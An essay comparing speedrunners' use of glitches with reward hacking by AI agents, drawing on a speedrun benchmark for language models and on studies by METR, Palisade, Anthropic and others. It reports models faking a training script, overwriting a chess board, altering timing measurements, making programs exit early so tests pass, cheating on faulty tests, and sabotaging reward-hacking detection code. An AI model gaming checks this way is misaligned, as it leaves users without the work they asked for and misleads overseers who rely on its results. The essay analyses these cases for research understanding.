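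### Language models as speedrunners

Language models have read about glitches and can reason about code, so they start with some of the outside knowledge that Bailey's critic had in mind. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well agents built on these models could speedrun nine games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Mario Kart 64*, *Pokémon Blue/Red* and *Civilization*, along with less familiar open-source games of similar types. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and 5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Flash, and Inkling-Small.

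The benchmark has three settings. In the online setting, the agent looks at the screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions. In the other two, it writes a complete list of inputs, much as the author of a tool-assisted run does. It starts from scratch in one and with a slow route that works in the other. In both, it learns after each attempt how many frames the run took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. It usually has 200 turns to improve.

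No agent matched a human record within the normal budget, and the best agent took more than twice the record time on average. In the online *Pokémon* test, which ends at the first gym badge, Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of play. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record comes from a glitchless run, so glitches don't explain the gap.

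Agents did much worse when they started with a slow route. On the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to Mario, the researchers gave them a route of 9,498 frames. Most models that began with nothing finished around four or five times faster than they did with the route. The advantage disappeared when Fujinuma and colleagues let agents score up to 200 of their own attempts in each turn:

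| Model on *SuperTux* | From scratch | Slow route, one attempt per turn | Slow route, up to 200 scored attempts per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 frames | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

The best of these runs came within 7% of the human record. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% after about 220,000 scored attempts. That many attempts would cover less than 0.4% of the 60 million sequences in the earlier example. A real run has thousands of frames, so the model must have been doing better than guessing.

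The slow route probably holds agents back because one bad edit can ruin everything after it, so small changes are safer than a new plan. In Gwern's terms, agents have trouble unseeing the route. With better starting material, GPT-5.6-sol still made some progress, taking three frames off a 2003 tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.*, though speedrunners had long since beaten that run.

Fujinuma and colleagues report no case of an agent finding or using a glitch. In *Mario Kart 64*, the record run takes a shortcut that skips most of the track, but every model drove the ordinary way around. The models may still have known about the shortcut. None finished the race from scratch, so their results all come from runs that began with a slow route. The benchmark is also a limited test of glitch hunting because it measures speed and several of its tasks are single short levels.

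Familiarity with a game didn't help much either. The researchers compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, an open-source equivalent that probably appears far less in the models' training data. No model improved its starting route in *Pokémon* by more than 1%, while two improved theirs in *Tuxemon* by about 6% and 7%. But four of the ten models never produced a *Tuxemon* run that reached the goal, so *Tuxemon* wasn't simply easier.

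Language models therefore narrow the gap with human speedrunners more in knowledge than in finding new glitches. They can start with a speedrunner's ideas about what might break, and if they can score their attempts quickly, they can refine a short route almost to record pace. Finding an unknown glitch may take much longer. A speedrunner found a way to run code inside *Super Mario Bros.* in 2026, about 40 years after its release, whereas GLM 5.2's run on *Super Mario Land* lasted about 114 hours.

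## Does it matter whose goal is pursued and whether the exploit is allowed?

Speedrunners choose their own goal, and nobody, including Nintendo, is worse off when a runner uses the Ganondoor glitch to skip most of the dungeons. AI developers, by contrast, set a task because they want the result. A program that scores well without producing that result has failed them, even if its method is as ingenious as a speedrunner's.

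The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a task where the goal, as in speedrunning, was to reduce the time taken. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked models to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the script so that it copied a reference model and added random noise to imitate the effects of training. A speedrunner who makes the credits appear early has met the goal of an any% category, but o1-preview's script would run fast without giving its user a newly trained model.

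Players seem to make a similar distinction. Backus (2025), in *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, interviewed six players and watched two recorded livestreams. The players objected to people exploiting bugs mainly when it spoiled the game for somebody else, as in a competitive match. Six people are too few to represent players in general, but their standard fits both cases here. A speedrun of a single-player game doesn't spoil it for anyone, and rivals can use the same glitch, whereas the script leaves the user worse off.

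### How speedrunners decide what counts as cheating

In *Code is Law*, Hemmingsen (2020) calls speedrunning a metagame, in which players create a new game within an existing one and set their own goal and rules. The designers' intentions therefore don't bind them. On this view, a game's code is more like physics than a rulebook, since it determines what can happen but forbids nothing. Hemmingsen compares glitches to the Fosbury Flop, the backwards high-jump technique, which looked wrong to people who knew the old technique but broke no rule of the sport.

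Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* separates a game's implicit rules, which players assume, from its explicit rules, which the code enforces. In *Ocarina of Time*, a runner can skip the first three dungeons by using a well-timed sideways hop to get Link through the closed Door of Time, though most players assume he can't pass through a closed door. Scully-Blaker argues that runners break only implicit rules, because nobody can break an explicit one.

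Cheat codes are a problem for this account. Programmers put these secret inputs in the game, so the code allows them, yet speedrunners ban them. Ricksand raises this objection in the journal *Game Studies* and adds that Scully-Blaker never defines a glitch. The objection seems right to me, because what the code allows doesn't determine what a category should allow, so someone has to write further rules.

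Hemmingsen sorts the usual bans into four groups. Runners may not modify the hardware, alter the game's code, deceive the people who check the run, or use cheat codes. The hardware ban includes tilting the cartridge in the console to cause glitches in *Ocarina of Time*, and watching the console's memory during a run. The ban on deception includes splicing, or joining pieces of several attempts and presenting them as one.

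The ban on cheat codes is the hardest to explain. In *Grand Theft Auto IV*, a player can restore health by dialling a secret number on the character's phone, but every category forbids this. In *Ocarina of Time*, runners may use a glitch that makes Link practically invincible. Both make the game much easier. Hemmingsen explains the difference by arguing that speedrunners value subverting the designers' intentions above skill and even above knowledge of the game. Dialling the phone number doesn't subvert those intentions, because the designers meant it to work.

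| Action | Did the designers intend it? | Do any% rules usually allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping over a gap | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping through a wall | No | Yes |
| Entering a cheat code | Yes | No |
| Altering the game's code | No | No |

Speedrunning communities allow some techniques that a game's designers intended and ban others, and they do the same with techniques the designers didn't intend. The designers' intentions are therefore a poor guide to what is allowed. In AI development, what is intended and what is allowed usually match, because the person who wants the result also writes the instructions. An agent that disregarded those intentions, as speedrunners disregard a game designer's, would be working against its own user.

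Runners also revise their rules when a glitch removes something they enjoy. A glitch in *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* lets players jump to the game's ending, and it cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. Runners kept that record and created a separate category without the glitch. An AI developer who finds an exploit can also rewrite the task, but has little reason to keep the old version.

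Written rules do not prevent disputes. In October 2025, the *Super Mario Bros.* leaderboard began letting runners switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. Moderators voted to ban this a few months later, and Kotaku's *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunner Claims He's Being Sabotaged* (2026) reports that the runner Niftski accused a rival and some moderators of conspiring against him. The leaderboard reversed the ban in July 2026. But runners always knew the current rule and could argue about it in public.

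### The 2026 glitch in *Super Mario Bros.*

In 2026, a team found a way to run its own code in *Super Mario Bros.* using only the controllers. The search started from a crash in the game's Japanese sequel, *The Lost Levels*, according to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026). The glitch works on the game's version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese disk drive for Nintendo's console. This version loads its code into memory that the console can overwrite during play.

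In the team's account on TASVideos, the player first finishes the game, which replaces enemies called Goombas with Buzzy Beetles. Unlike Goombas, Buzzy Beetles turn to face the player when they land. In a glitched underwater level, the player leads one to where it will take up an enemy slot until only one slot is left. Bowser needs two slots, so when he appears, the game looks for the second one beyond the end of the list and overwrites the first zero it finds.

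Doing this twice corrupts the number that records the character's current action, such as jumping or climbing. The game uses that number to choose which code to run next, so the corrupted value sends the processor to the graphics chip's registers, which are not meant to hold code. There the processor reads the height of a nearby squid as an instruction. If the squid is at the right height and the player is using Luigi, this instruction changes one byte of the code that controls power-ups.

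The player then resets the console, starts World 3-1 and hits a block that contains a power-up. When the power-up finishes rising, the altered code sends the processor to the controller inputs. Twelve frames of button presses set the game's current world to 8 and start the ending.

According to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*, all this takes 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 20 seconds longer than the any% record. It needs a tool-assisted run, and the replay doesn't always work on a real console because it depends on how two chips happen to line up when the power comes on. The team got it to work at least three times.

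TASVideos accepted the run into its Alternative class. Its Standard class allows code execution only in an any% speedrun, and this run was slower than the existing one. The run's makers had said that "its primary goal is to achieve the impossible". The glitch has had little effect on the live leaderboards so far. Kotaku and HotHardware expected a faster version to get its own category instead of replacing current records.

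The question matters more for *The Lost Levels*, where a similar glitch found in 2025 saves 17 seconds in the final level. The speedrun.com newsletter *Mario's Next ACE* reports that some players see code execution as a long-sought goal, while others want it off the leaderboards. The two groups disagree about which competition the glitch belongs in, but neither thinks the people who found it did anything dishonest.

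### Doctored runs and reward tampering

A run can look quite ordinary and still be a cheat. In 2020, moderators of the *Minecraft* leaderboard investigated Dream, a popular YouTuber, over two items that runners need to reach the final boss. Players can get ender pearls by trading gold, with about a 4.7% chance per trade, and blaze rods by killing monsters that drop one half the time. Over six livestreams, Dream got pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 monsters. The expected numbers were

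262 × 0.047 ≈ 12 pearl trades

305 × 0.5 ≈ 153 rods

With 305 monsters, luck typically moves the total by about 9 rods (one standard deviation). Dream was 58 above the expected number. The moderators allowed for the chance that they had picked an unusually lucky period, still put the odds of such luck at 1 in 7.5 trillion, and removed the run. Dream denied cheating at first, then said in 2021 that he hadn't realised a modification that raised the drop rates was active.

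The strangeness of a result is a poor test of whether someone cheated. The Ganondoor glitch looks far stranger than Dream's lucky streak, but anyone with a copy of *Ocarina of Time* can use it, whereas Dream's game had different odds from his rivals'.

The closest equivalent in AI is an agent that changes the game it is supposed to win. Researchers at Palisade, which studies risks from AI, told language models to beat a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position.

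Reward tampering goes a step further by changing the mechanism that records or computes the reward instead of acting within the task. In speedrunning, the equivalent would be doctoring the timer, which Dream was not accused of doing. OpenAI's o3 did something very similar in one of METR's tests, which asked it to write a fast program for a graphics chip and scored the program by its running time. It first copied the answer from a reference solution, in code it had labelled a "cheating route". Later it altered the time measurements so that it could record any running time.

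Speedrunners can prevent much of this by allowing only inputs sent through the controller port. A coding agent, however, normally works by editing and running files, and it may have access to the files that score it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification exists physically, as code on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. An agent acting in the world might alter the specification, which one sealed inside a simulator can't do.

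### Can anyone separate playing well from breaking the game?

The "speedrun ruiner" proposal to automatically block glitches depends on telling these two apart. Its author compares a player who broke the game with an agent that broke its simulator and never learned the task.

One commenter objected that the tool would be either impossible or unnecessary. If human feedback can't teach a system where the fuzzy boundary lies, the tool won't work. If it can, developers could use the same feedback to train the agent directly, and the tool would only let them do this with fewer resources. The author partly agreed but defended the tool as one more safeguard that takes few resources.

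That defence is stronger than it sounds. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The judges knew what grasping was, but they had a bad view. A tool that read the positions of the hand and the object from the simulator's memory could have caught the trick.

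A second commenter worried that a successful tool would block solutions people want, such as a very good virtual world that gives people wonderful experiences by cutting their senses off from reality. The commenter thought the future would be much worse without such worlds, even though they look like a trick for satisfying human wishes. This objection is harder to answer, because better detection would make the tool block them more reliably.

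Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from good to bad. Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is at the good end. It surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The example at the bad end is a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. If the blocks are equally tall, either action raises that face by one block. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

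The two examples differ in how much the designers wanted beyond what they scored. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, so Move 37, a strange but legal move that helped it win, gave them what they wanted. The Lego designers wanted a stack and scored height as a stand-in. A tool that flagged whatever experts found odd might have blocked Move 37 and let the Lego trick through.

The answer can also depend on the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues write that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. Researchers in that setting view exploits much as speedrunners do.

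Speedrunners have no general definition either. Hemmingsen knows of no glitchless category that bans all glitches, or even most of them, and says the label really means that certain glitches are banned. In the huge role-playing game *Morrowind*, the 2020 record for the category "No Major Glitches" was 4 minutes 56 seconds. Few people would say the runner played the game as its writers hoped, but the run followed a public list of rules.

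### When models know they are cheating

Unlike older game-playing agents, language models often have some idea of what their designers want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in scoring code and tampered with task set-ups, but disavowed such strategies when asked and showed that they knew users didn't want them. In METR's tests of o3 before its release, between 1% and 2% of attempts contained some form of reward hacking.

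What a model says afterwards is weak evidence of what it was doing, since it might have learned which answer people like. The "cheating route" label is better evidence because o3 wrote it while working on the task. A speedrunner using a clip might also admit that the designers never wanted it, but the runner would add that the category allows it, and o3 had no such rule to point to.

Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when cheating is forbidden but appears to be accepted. Agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed that test, report the fault, or write code that passed it, which the instructions prohibited. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first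 round, when the record was still empty.

The agents could not have copied anyone at that stage. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Copying came later and had a stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.

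Speedrunning would resemble specification gaming in AI if the rules banned splicing but moderators kept putting spliced runs on the leaderboard. Runners would soon learn that the moderators' decisions counted more than the written rule. With glitches, the moderators' decisions normally match the written rule.

### What permission changes

An experiment at Anthropic separated the exploit from the permission to use it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to make a program exit early with a success signal, so that the tests seemed to pass.

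The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model links cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the link. Anthropic compares this to the party game Mafia, in which friends lie to one another without anyone concluding that they are dishonest.

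Speedrunners are in much the same position as the Mafia players. The same clip is allowed in an any% run but breaks the rules of a glitchless one. If Anthropic's explanation is right, we can't predict what a model will learn from using an exploit unless we also know whether the model was told that the exploit is allowed. Comparing a forbidden exploit with a speedrun glitch leaves out this permission, which made the difference in the experiment.

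Permission solves only part of the developer's problem, however, because the model that had permission still produced code that passed its tests without doing the job. Permission is enough for speedrunners because nobody depends on the result. The experiment was designed to make cheating likely, with vulnerable tasks and advance information about the tricks. It therefore shows that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

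Nobody seems to have tested whether anything similar happens to speedrunners. *Born to Run* (Brewer, 2017) used interviews and online discussions to study a different question, how the community comes to define cheating. To test the effect on speedrunners, researchers would have to follow people before and after they took up glitched runs, or compare those who use permitted glitches with those caught doctoring a run, and measure their honesty in other activities. Until someone does this, the idea that permission protects speedrunners as it protected Anthropic's model is only a guess.
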